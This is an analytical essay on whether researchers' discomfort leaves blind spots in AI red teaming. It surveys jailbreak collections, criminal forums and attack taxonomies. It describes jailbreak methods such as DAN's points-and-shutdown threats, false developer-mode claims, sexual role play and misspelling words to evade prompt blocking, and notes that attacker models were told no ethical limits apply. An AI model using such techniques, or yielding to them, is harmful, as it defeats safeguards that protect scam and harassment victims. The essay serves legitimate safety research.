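# Researchers' ethical discomfort and the blind spots of AI red teaming

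## Red teaming, attack styles and the test for a blind spot

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its faults so that someone can fix them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, and during the Cold War American planners had a "red team" play the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed the term, and AI companies took it from there. The term is still loosely defined. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 papers and six real exercises and found no agreement on the scope of the activity, its structure or what counts as success.

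Some red teaming is unpleasant. To find out how a chatbot holds up, a tester may have to threaten it, bully it, press it into sexual role play or coax a fraudster's script out of it. People who misuse chatbots can do the same without an ethics committee's approval. If researchers avoid such attacks, defences based on their research may be weakest where real misuse is common. To establish whether researchers do avoid them, and whether squeamishness is the reason, we need to distinguish the different things people mean by a "nasty" attack.

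### Safety training and jailbreaks

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained on a vast body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. At that stage, it may continue a request for a poison recipe much as it would a request for a soup recipe. Safety training is meant to change this. In the common methods, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. For a dangerous request, the preferred answer is a refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a tension between this training and the model's older tendency to continue the text, which remains and can return after a small change in an instruction's position. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) adds that such training may fail on attacks absent from the training data and can also make the model refuse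 harmless requests.

Developers therefore add further layers. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which separate filters check the inputs and outputs of a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or rules forbid. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *SoK*. An attacker takes a harmful request P, which the model would normally refuse, applies some transformation T to it, and sends the model T(P) instead. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the answer fulfils P. The judge sees the original request but never T(P), because the transformation may have hidden the intent.

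Some jailbreaks need access to the model's internal workings. Others need only the ability to send text and read the reply, which *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) and much of the field call "black-box" access. Threats, insults and lies need only black-box access, so anyone who can chat with the model can try them.

### Who does it

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) reports that company employees do a good deal of red teaming, alongside contracted experts, volunteers, crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) and ordinary users. Some companies outsource the job, and *Organization Matters* (2025) includes interviews with staff at outsourcing firms. That study found academic red teaming more systematic and more ethically motivated, while industry teams worked within tighter operational constraints.

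Government institutes also take part. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, credit the UK's AI Security Institute with a prize competition that drew at least a thousand people. Pay in the exercises they reviewed ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of a security professional's time. But most published work now describes automated methods, in which a language model, called the attacker model, writes most of the attacks on another model. These methods appear in 190 of the 228 works in that review. Hobbyists also post jailbreaks on public websites, and in a few academic papers, researchers collect those jailbreaks and measure how well they work.

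### How the attacker behaves and what the attacker wants

The formula T(P) separates the attacker's goal from the attacker's method, which people often conflate. P is the harm category, meaning what the attacker wants from the model, such as a scam script. T is the attack style, meaning how the attacker tries to get it, such as by flattering the model or lying to it. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 harm categories with 11 attack styles in a grid of 154 combinations. An attacker can use one style for many harm categories, or many styles for the same category.

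Each of the four kinds of attack that researchers might find distasteful can fall on either side of this divide.

| Kind | As an attack style: aimed at the model | As a harm category: written by the model for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | A user tells the model that it will face deletion unless it answers | A user asks for a blackmail letter to a former colleague |
| Cruelty | A user humiliates the model over many messages until it gives way | A user asks for messages to torment a classmate |
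| Sexual coercion | A user keeps pressing a model into sexual role play after it declines, to wear down its other rules | A user asks for messages that pressure an adult ex-partner into sending nude pictures |
| Deception | A user poses as a nurse to get information about overdoses | A user asks for a phone script in which the caller poses as a bank |

Mixing the two columns causes much confusion. Someone who searches the literature for "threats" will find papers on whether models write threatening letters, not on whether threatening a model works, and may wrongly conclude that researchers have covered the subject well. The likely reasons for neglect differ too. Criminal law on sexual images concerns what the model produces, whereas unease about bullying something that answers like a person concerns how the tester behaves. A single attack can also belong in both columns, as when a user deceives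 the model about who is asking to get a script for deceiving someone else.

A red-teaming exercise can test for abusive output while ruling out one abusive way of eliciting it. Feffer and colleagues document an example in their 2026 review. In 2021, researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, asked crowdworkers to get a chatbot to produce hate speech, profanity and personal attacks, including threats. The instructions also told the crowdworkers to avoid clearly offensive wording in their own messages.

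### What makes a gap a blind spot

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, gives the field's main aim as coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of everything harmful that a system might do. A blind spot is a particular failure of coverage: an attack that people use in the wild, and that matters there, but that researchers rarely test or record. ("In the wild" means outside any study, whether the user is a hobbyist or a criminal.)

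Coverage figures can hide blind spots. Wang and colleagues measure coverage as the share of cells in their grid for which they have found an attack. The grid has no column for threatening the model, so they could get a perfect score without anyone ever having threatened it.

The same problem arises with the instructions that testers receive. Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacker model then followed each version against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model being tested, and Feffer and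 colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". These were simulations, and human testers might follow their instructions less closely than a program does. Still, it is plausible that the tastes of whoever writes the instructions could affect the findings.

### Four conditions

Plausible is some way short of shown. The claim that squeamishness has caused a blind spot around a given attack holds only if all four of these are true:

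1. Use: people use the attack in the wild.
2. Neglect: research covers it less than that use warrants.
3. Effect: the attack works on models, or its product does harm.
4. Cause: aversion explains the neglect, rather than law, low effectiveness, cost or other priorities.

Academic papers are a poor guide to which attacks people actually use. Majumdar and colleagues point out that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in the literature. Evidence of real attacks therefore has to come from sources such as forums, company logs and criminal cases.

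An attack is neglected if it receives less attention than it deserves, so a low count of papers cannot establish neglect alone. A rare attack with trivial results deserves little attention. Companies may also routinely test attacks that are missing from journals. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements often hide red teaming from view.

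An attack style has an effect if it works better than simply asking. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack works. Papers define this rate differently, and Xu and colleagues warn that an attack can score well and then fail to reproduce consistently. For a harm category, the test is whether the letter or script would hurt somebody once written.

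Cause is the hardest of the four to establish, because factors other than ethical discomfort also affect what gets tested. One is limited time. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to go after whatever was easy to trigger, and harder kinds of harm may have gone untested for that reason alone. Another is priorities. The first edition of *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers only weapons of mass destruction, explosives and hacking, on the grounds that models are already highly capable in those areas, so its omission of scams need not reflect discomfort. Legal limits, including contractual ones, can also stop a study. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models for the 2026 experiments, received no reply, and did not test those models.

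Low effectiveness is relevant to two conditions of the test. The effect condition concerns whether the attack works, and the cause condition concerns what researchers believed when they passed it over. They may have wrongly believed it was useless, which would be a mistake of judgement unrelated to taste.

### Aversion in people, rules and tools

Aversion takes more than one form. The obvious one is a tester's feeling of not wanting to type the message or read the reply. Such feelings do not always lead to neglect. Feffer and colleagues encountered narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing their results, but they still published and called for better protection of reviewers.

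A rule based on its makers' aversion can constrain people who don't share it. Meta's ban on offensive wording applied to every crowdworker, including any who would have been comfortable using it. But Meta's instructions give no reason for the ban. Its drafters may have found swearing distasteful, or they may have wanted subtler attacks. A rule is good evidence of aversion only if there is a record of why its makers adopted it.

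Tools can have the same effect even when nobody feels discomfort. The attacker model in the 2026 experiments was safety-trained and produced refusals when its step-by-step reasoning mode was on, so the researchers switched the mode off. Instructions for attacker models commonly state that no legal or ethical limits apply, presumably to prevent such refusals. If a team has no workaround or does not notice the refusals, its results will include few of the attacks that the tool refuses to write.

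### An invented case

This case and its numbers are made up. Users discover that a chatbot will explain how to get prescription drugs without a prescription if they threaten to hurt a pet. The attack style is a threat, and the harm category is drug crime. On a forum where people share jailbreaks, 120 of 1,000 posts use this threat. Of 200 academic papers on jailbreaks, two test it.

It is clear enough that people use the threat and likely that red teams neglect it, but how much attention it deserves depends partly on its effect. A laboratory therefore tries 100 drug requests in three wordings. The model complies with 5 of the plain requests, 9 of those with a polite plea and 30 of those with the threat. The comparison with the plea shows that the threat has an effect that emotional language in general does not, so the effect condition is met.

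The laboratory then asks 40 researchers who have published jailbreak papers why they never tested the threat. Twenty-five had not heard of it, ten assumed that existing tests of emotional manipulation covered it, three found it distasteful, and two had legal advice against it. If they answered honestly, this is a real blind spot, but squeamishness explains very little of it, so a better list of attacks would do more good than counselling for testers.

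Suppose instead that 30 of the 40 had seen the forum, run a cheap pilot, found that the threat worked, and dropped it because nobody wanted to write such messages. All four conditions would hold, and the aversion would lie with the testers themselves. The conditions would also hold if they had dropped it because their laboratory's guidelines forbid any mention of cruelty to animals, and the minutes record that the drafters found the subject repugnant. In that case the aversion would be built into the rule, so hiring less squeamish testers would not help.

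## What hobbyists and criminals do

Hobbyists are easier to study than criminals. Their public posts go back to ChatGPT's early days, and chat logs show what people type when they aren't writing for an audience. Criminals have more reason to be secretive, but researchers also read the forums where some of them discuss AI and trade tools and advice.

### DAN and its points

The best-known early jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), tells ChatGPT to play a character of that name who has broken free of the usual rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced the first copy in their collection to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Variants began to appear elsewhere on Reddit and on Discord about a month later.

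DAN prompts often included a points system. In the version that Shen and colleagues chose as most typical, the character starts with 10 points, called "tokens". It loses five each time it refuses a question on policy grounds and gains five each time it answers in character, so refusing the first two questions would leave it with none. The scoring appeared beyond this one version, since "tokens" is among the ten most distinctive words of the whole family of prompts, which circulated until October 2023. Other versions threatened the model with being shut down.

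This counts as a threat, because the user tells the model it will be penalized for refusing, but it is a very mild one. The penalty is part of a game, and most researchers could probably type the threat without discomfort. Shen and colleagues describe DAN's strategy as turning ChatGPT into another character and repeating that this character need not follow the rules, and they don't treat the penalty as a threat.

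*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) similarly sorted early prompts into three broad types, which were pretending, shifting the model's attention to another task, and claiming special privileges. Pretending was the most common and appeared in all but two prompts. A prompt could have several labels, but none of the three types was for threats. If a threat is part of a role-playing game, as in DAN, a study like this will label the prompt as pretending. A low count of threats might therefore mean either that users seldom make them or that nobody labelled them.

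### What users post

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Their 14 sources were three sections of Reddit, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They mostly relied on users' tags, such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass", to decide what counted as a jailbreak. As a check, three people each labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and their labels agreed almost perfectly.

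To sort the jailbreaks, the team measured the similarity of every pair of texts by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5 and used a program to find clusters. It found 131 clusters, but only 11 had nine or more prompts. The team read those 11 and named each after its main strategy.

Several of the 11 families of jailbreak prompts use deception. In the "Advanced" family, users falsely tell ChatGPT that it is running in a developer mode, and some add that its knowledge is out of date. In other families, they invent a fictional world or claim that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules. None of the 11 families is built around threatening the model.

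That absence is weak evidence, because the method finds text that people copy. DAN's points system shows up because users pasted it repeatedly. If a thousand people each threatened a chatbot in their own words, their messages would have too little wording in common for the method to group them into a family.

Cruelty in the collection is mostly something users ask the model for. The "Toxic" family requires profanity in every sentence. When Shen and colleagues tried these prompts on medical questions, the model answered one about joint pain by suggesting that the user take painkillers or cut off their arms. More than 22% of the answers to "Toxic" prompts scored as toxic on an automated test, against 0.01% for the original DAN family. Another family, "Opposite", sets up two characters, and the second contradicts and disparages the first one's answers. The model is insulting its own replies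 at the user's request, which is different from a user bullying the model until it gives in.

Some prompts in the collection also have sexual aims, though Shen and colleagues did not count them. One of the 11 large families has "explicit" among its most distinctive words. ChatGPT would write political campaign emails when asked, although OpenAI's policy then forbade it. When a prompt from the "Exception" family was added, the model refused, saying "My sole purpose is satisfying men's desires, not writing email campaigns".

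For most posted jailbreaks, nobody can tell what the user wanted. One of the three websites, JailbreakChat, collected universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work with whatever harmful request the user adds. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people uploaded candidates, the site vetted them briefly, and members voted them up or down based on whether they worked. The site's ranking is therefore a fair guide to which attack styles users found effective in 2023. But it doesn't show which categories of harm they sought, because each user filled in the request in private.

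### What users type

Chat logs avoid this problem, since they contain the request as well as the method. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, searched two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They took the conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, discarded harmful requests that used no trick, and kept only messages that had drawn a harmful answer, which left 16,854 messages.

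Jiang and colleagues read about 200 of these messages by hand and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the rest for those tactics and new ones, recording 105,438 uses, about six per message. The team merged near-duplicates into 5,688 clusters, which the paper rounds to 5,700.

Among the 20 largest clusters, very specific instructions come first at 5.9%, followed by fictional justifications at 5.3%. "Sexual character assignment", in which the user gives the model a sexual persona, accounts for 0.9%. None of the 20 is about threats. A cluster labeled "dehumanization of AI", at 2.0%, might include insults, but it could just as well cover telling the model to drop its human-like manners.

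Those 20 clusters make up only about 26% of the total, so the other 5,668 could easily include threats. A few of the tactics that Jiang and colleagues give as examples put pressure on the model without quite threatening it. In these, the user forcefully commands the model to answer, sets up blame for non-compliance, or casts the model as a low-ranking soldier and speaks as its superior officer. The hand-written list includes asking politely but has no entry for threats.

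Sexual aims are much more visible. The hand-written list has its own entry for role play as a sexual character, and at least six of the list's examples involve sexual stories, scripts or personas. One newly discovered tactic is to claim falsely that the target of a harmful request has consented. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common sexual requests are. The moderation filter also screens for sexual content, along with violence, hate and harassment, which probably raised the share of sexual requests and lowered the share of, say, politely worded scam emails.

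Jiang and colleagues also used only conversations with a single message and a single reply. This matters a good deal for coercion, because the data would not include a user who insults a chatbot for an hour until it complies. The jailbreaker Valen Tagliabue has used an abusive style, which took some personal toll, and if that kind of abuse builds up over many messages, the study will miss it.

### Newer collections

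Most of the material so far dates from 2023 and early 2024, when models were easier to fool. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025. Of these, 85 came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 15 from security forums. The most common style varied by platform. On GitHub, 67% of the attacks were technical, such as hiding a request in computer code, while 48% of those on Reddit relied on role play.

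On Discord, 52% of the attacks, or about 44, were "psychological". This is the closest figure to a count of coercion in any of these collections, but the category is much broader. Gasmi and colleagues use the word for emotional manipulation, deference to authority, invented crises and sales tactics such as false scarcity. It would presumably cover both a threat to delete the model and a sob story about a sick relative. The paper has no separate figure for threats.

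The team's search method may also have affected what they found. Their software first looked for posts containing terms from a list of 127, which the team had adapted from existing security taxonomies, and a language model then judged whether those posts were relevant. But someone who posts that a chatbot "caved when I screamed at it" uses no computer security terms. The search could therefore easily miss attacks that the taxonomies leave out, even though its purpose is to find attacks missing from established tests.

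*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations on a range of measures. This held even in specialist communities, and jailbreaks did not become more complex over time. Shen and colleagues had found jailbreaks to be about 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts, but a longer prompt is not necessarily more complex, and longer prompts did not reliably work better. The 2025 study doesn't settle whether hobbyists threaten models, but it suggests that testers would learn more about hobbyists' attacks by trying simple social pressure, which anyone can apply, than by writing intricate prompts.

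### Who jailbreaks, and what for

Jailbreaking is a fairly ordinary hobby. David McCarthy runs a Discord server with almost 9,000 jailbreakers, some of whom want adult content. In Shen and colleagues' data, 803 accounts shared jailbreaks, 632 of them only once. Twenty-eight kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest of these shared 36 jailbreaks across three Discord servers in 250 days.

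Far more people try jailbreaking chatbots than post about it. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert screened a representative sample of 3,270 adults in Britain and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter of these regular users said they had tried jailbreaking.

The survey defined jailbreaking broadly. Grosse and Ebert first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, then whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway, so rewording a wrongly refused question would count. People gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as having fun, testing the limits or getting information. Someone looking for sexual material could truthfully have given any of these, so we can't tell from the survey how common that aim is. Casual jailbreakers seem at least as likely as the experts to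 try shouting at a chatbot, but Grosse and Ebert didn't ask about methods, so the attack styles of this large group are almost unknown.

Even enthusiasts keep some jailbreaks to themselves. A family of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest the delay was deliberate, since users had asked one another not to post the prompts in public, where the companies might notice. Forums show only what people are willing to share, and people have a reason to withhold attacks that work well. Embarrassment could also keep people from sharing sexual or abusive attacks, though nobody has measured this.

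### What criminals do with chatbots

The most detailed recent study of criminals' use of AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), by three researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels by keyword and found 97,895 threads on AI from November 2022 to December 2025. They sorted these by topic, partly with software, and two of them closely read and coded about 3,200 threads. One read more than 20,000 further discussions.

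They found a lot of talk about AI but rather little disruption. None of the AI topics the software identified drew more than 100 new threads in a month, although the software left many threads unsorted, so the true numbers are higher. AI had made the most difference in schemes that were already heavily automated, including tricking search engines for profit, running fake social media accounts and some kinds of romance scam, in which the fraudster courts a victim online and then asks for money. When forum members shared methods for using AI text and images, the purpose was usually fraud, small-scale passive income or harassment.

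For a time, the forums were full of advertisements for "dark AI", chatbots supposedly without safeguards. WormGPT was the most famous. Hughes and colleagues saw many requests for free access to these tools but hardly any accounts of success with them. The apparent makers of one product admitted, as they were leaving the market, that it was little more than ChatGPT without restrictions and that anyone could get equally good results with a known jailbreak.

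Since early 2024, talk of jailbreaking the mainstream models has largely replaced talk of dark AI. But after late 2024 users grew frustrated with jailbreaking too, complaining that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to openly available models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because no company can update the model. These models were slower and their output was worse. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of claims about AI, concluded that safeguards were making large-scale criminal use harder for beginners.

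Others sell access to uncensored chatbots. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals. It appears in Google's search results and has a public price list with five tiers. According to security researchers at ThreatDown, it resells jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Customers of such a service benefit from a jailbreak without writing one, so counting the people who write jailbreaks would understate how many criminals rely on them.

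The forum study covers the "cybercrime underground" but not organised crime groups or states, so it provides little evidence about large gangs that run scams or extortion as an industry. It may also miss successful criminals who keep their methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that boasting is good advertising on these forums, and that real breakthroughs would have left more of a trace. This is persuasive about people who sell tools to other criminals, but less so about a lone blackmailer, who has nothing to sell there.

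They also had a language model pick out the threads about "vibe coding", which means having a chatbot write software from plain-language requests. Taken by itself, this selection was badly misleading because it made a small topic look dominant and missed uses of AI that were more common in the random samples. Gasmi and colleagues' collection also passed through a language model, so it could have a similar bias.

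### Scams, and whether they need a jailbreak

A fraudster has to get round a model's safeguards only if the model would refuse the plain request. Shen and colleagues' experiments show how much refusal depended on the model and the harm category in 2023. The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policy restricted, leaving out child sexual abuse. They put the questions to six models, first plainly and then with 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 large families. The table gives the share of attempts that got an actual answer, averaged over the jailbreaks.

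| Model | Fraud: plain request | Fraud: with jailbreak | Pornography: plain request | Pornography: with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.7% | 63.2% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 62.3% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| PaLM2 | 27.3% | 55.9% | 69.3% | 44.6% |
| ChatGLM | 34.7% | 55.4% | 68.0% | 73.0% |
| Vicuna | 26.7% | 59.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Dolly | 88.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 93.0% |

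ChatGPT rarely answered questions about fraud without the jailbreak, but usually did with it. The jailbreak barely changed how often Dolly answered them, an open model whose developers had not trained it on human preferences. Most models answered most plain questions about pornography, and the jailbreaks made PaLM2 answer fewer of them. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which may have been tamer than what users of adult chatbots ask for, so these figures don't show that hobbyists had no use for jailbreaks.

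The fraud figures are also out of date. When Shen and colleagues repeated the test on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the same jailbreaks across all 13 categories had dropped from 68.5% to 10.3%. With many of the jailbreaks attached, the model would not even add one and one, which suggests that OpenAI had started to block the prompts themselves. The fix was easy to get around, since misspelling a tenth of the words raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

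The messages used in real scams often contain nothing a safeguard would catch. A romance scammer needs affectionate messages, which a chatbot will write for anybody. They are criminal only because of who sends them and why. Consistent with this, Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had mostly adopted mainstream, legitimate products rather than special criminal ones. A red team that asks for "a scam script" is therefore testing a cruder request than many fraudsters need to make.

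The resulting financial losses and suffering are much harder to estimate. Hughes and colleagues counted threads, and a thread about romance scams could reflect one failed attempt or hundreds of victims. Official fraud figures count victims and losses, but victims of scams or extortion seldom know whether a chatbot wrote the messages. AI companies are better placed to know, because they can read the conversations on their own services. Some publish reports on misuse they have caught, but they choose which cases to include and have reason to prefer clever operations to dull ones, and they can't report operations they missed. Public incident databases depend heavily on press coverage, so they are likely to favour new and shocking cases. These sources can establish that a kind of misuse happens, but none gives a reliable rate for it.

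### Sexual images without consent

An attacker who wants sexual images of real people may not need to bypass a model's safeguards. In early 2026, people used Grok's image generator to make sexualised and violent pictures of real people without their consent, and Hughes and colleagues note that its makers had promoted it as having very few restrictions on sexual content. They contrast this "out of the box" misuse with work that takes skill, such as retraining an open model for a particular purpose. Retraining can also get round a developer's safeguards, and researchers at Anglia Ruskin University found that communities trading in child sexual abuse material were retraining models.

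Neither route involves threatening, flattering or lying to a chatbot. A red team could try every attack style in the literature and still miss the harm if nobody on the team was willing or allowed to make the plain request and look at the resulting image.

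## What the academic taxonomies include and leave out

Testers can use an attack taxonomy, a published classification of attacks, as a checklist. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, wrote that the design of its own jailbreak taxonomy "directly governs coverage". Tests are unlikely to include an attack style that the taxonomy leaves out.

Taxonomies can also affect defences. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations and asked whether each user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts unaided and 78.0% when its instructions included the team's taxonomy. Such a taxonomy presumably helps less in detecting jailbreak styles it omits.

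### Four taxonomies compared

The taxonomies in the table below are based on different kinds of evidence. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed people who attack models. Giarrusso and colleagues combined earlier classifications with what they saw students do in a red-teaming exercise. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, then sorted them into 507 entries in a grid of 24 cells. The MLCommons taxonomy comes from *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026).

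All four rows are attack styles. "Merged" means the style has no name of its own and would fall into a wider class. For Iyer and colleagues, the table describes the grid, not the 507 entries.

| Attack style | Inie and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Absent | Named: "manipulative and coercive persuasion" | Merged into "persuasion and deception" | Absent, if they count as social engineering |
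| Cruelty | Absent | Merged with threats | Merged into "persuasion and deception" | Absent, if it counts as social engineering |
| Sexual coercion | Absent | Absent | Merged into "persuasion and deception" | Absent when it takes more than one message |
| Deception | Named, as several techniques | Named, in several classes | Named, together with persuasion | Named: "content framing and deception" |

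Deception is well represented in the four taxonomies, but only one has a class for threats. None has a class for humiliating a model or for wearing it down through sexual role play.

Merging threats with compliments is often reasonable, because the difference may not matter for a taxonomy's purpose. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit. One of its four main classes is "competing objectives", for attacks that set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. Threats and flattery could both go there, so counting the attacks in that class wouldn't show how many were threats.

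Taxonomies also depend on which attacks their makers collect. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built theirs from 17 representative jailbreak attacks, which they tested on nine models. A taxonomy made this way can't include a style that no published attack has used.

### Twenty-eight interviews

Inie, Stray and Derczynski began interviewing in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when attacking language models had no agreed name. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others (snowball sampling). By the end of January 2023 they had talked to 28 people, including research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The video calls totaled 1,603 minutes, just under an hour each. After the first interview, the researchers made sure to ask people to attack a model live while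 sharing their screen.

They then marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts with 265 different tags and grouped the tags step by step. The result was a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five groups:

- Language strategies change the form of the prompt, for example by encoding it or writing it as computer code.
- Rhetorical strategies use methods that also work on people, such as distraction or asking for a little more each time.
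- "Possible worlds" strategies describe a setting in which different rules apply.
- Fictionalizing strategies use poems, games or characters, including DAN.
- Stratagems exploit how the software works, for example by regenerating an answer until a bad one appears.

None of the 35 techniques is a threat. The closest in name, the "strong arm attack", is typing what looks like an administrator's command in capital letters. Another, "servile language", is nearly the opposite of bullying, since the attacker writes prompts with words like "gladly".

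Two of the methods do apply pressure. Some interviewees put text in capitals to create urgency, and some described an emergency in which a person might be hurt unless the model did something it would normally refuse to do. The danger in such an emergency comes from the situation, but it would become a threat if the user promised to cause the harm. A user could drift from one to the other within a conversation, and a researcher coding the transcript would have to decide where the threat began.

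The first round of tags included "Strategy: urgency", but urgency is not among the 35 final techniques and appears only in the descriptions of capital letters and invented scenarios. "Threats" was also an early tag, but the researchers filed it under people's concerns, next to "safety" and "specific harm", so it probably refers to dangers from AI.

### How the study could have missed abuse

Inie and colleagues concluded that red teaming has five characteristics, including that it is non-malicious. They acknowledged that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also said that they were studying open sharing, and that their definition of red teaming would exclude a practice people kept to themselves.

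The researchers recruited people who openly shared what they did, found that they meant no harm, and made both features part of the definition. This is a sensible way to describe a community but a poor way to find out everything people do to chatbots. Someone who abuses a chatbot in private to get material for harassing an ex-partner would fall outside both the sample and the definition.

The definition alone would not exclude all abusive styles, because a tester can threaten a model without malice towards people. Recruitment is probably the bigger problem, since people may be happy to post a clever trick that uses a poem but less happy to post an hour of insults.

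One interviewee showed a hint of this embarrassment. He spoke of wanting to "subjugate" AI agents, and later asked the researchers not to make him stand out as the person who had said it. They removed even his participant number from the quotation. This was a single remark about the word he had used to describe the activity, and nothing suggested that he had abused a model. Still, it shows that at least one person in an otherwise talkative group worried about how dominating a machine would sound.

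Threats may be missing from the list because the interviewees didn't need them. Models were easy to fool at the time, and one professional said he was struggling to think of an occasion when his team had failed. The interviewees also hardly seem squeamish, since they cheerfully described getting models to recommend cannibalism or explain how to make methamphetamine. The researchers stopped at 28 interviews partly because new ones were adding little, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for this group at that time.

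Inie and colleagues chose not to report how many people used each technique, because their method aims to find which techniques exist, not how common they are. Readers therefore can't tell from the list whether a technique was popular or whether one person tried it once. They added that later taxonomies mostly overlap with theirs, which they took as confirmation. The overlap is weaker evidence if later researchers studied similar communities or borrowed from the same earlier lists.

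### A class for coercion

Giarrusso and colleagues did include coercion. One of the seven families in their taxonomy is persuasion, which has six classes, including appeals to authority, emotional appeals and urgency. The sixth is "manipulative and coercive persuasion", in which the attacker pressures the model or invokes bad consequences. Their example is a user who threatens to sue the company that developed the model. They based the persuasion family on work by Zeng and colleagues, whose list of 40 persuasion techniques includes threats.

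The team also measured how often people chose each style. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included eliciting gender bias, getting dangerous information and extracting a secret word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled every conversation by hand, often with several labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

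| Family | Conversations | Share of all conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion, all six classes | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning, such as gradual escalation | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
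| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Coercion appeared in at most 250 conversations (18.3%), the number that used any persuasion. It was the only technique in at most 36 (2.6%), because that was the count for the third most common technique used alone. The true figures could be far lower, since coercion is one of six classes in the persuasion family.

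When these students could choose their style freely, they mostly told stories and assigned roles. Hobbyists also favoured role play. However, the students were attacking a model for a university course, and people may behave better when they expect their teachers to read the conversation. None of the nine tasks asked for sexual material, so the exercise can't show how students would have pursued it.

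This team named threats as a class, gave an example and published it, which counts somewhat against the idea that researchers find threats too distasteful to write down.

### What MLCommons tests and keeps secret

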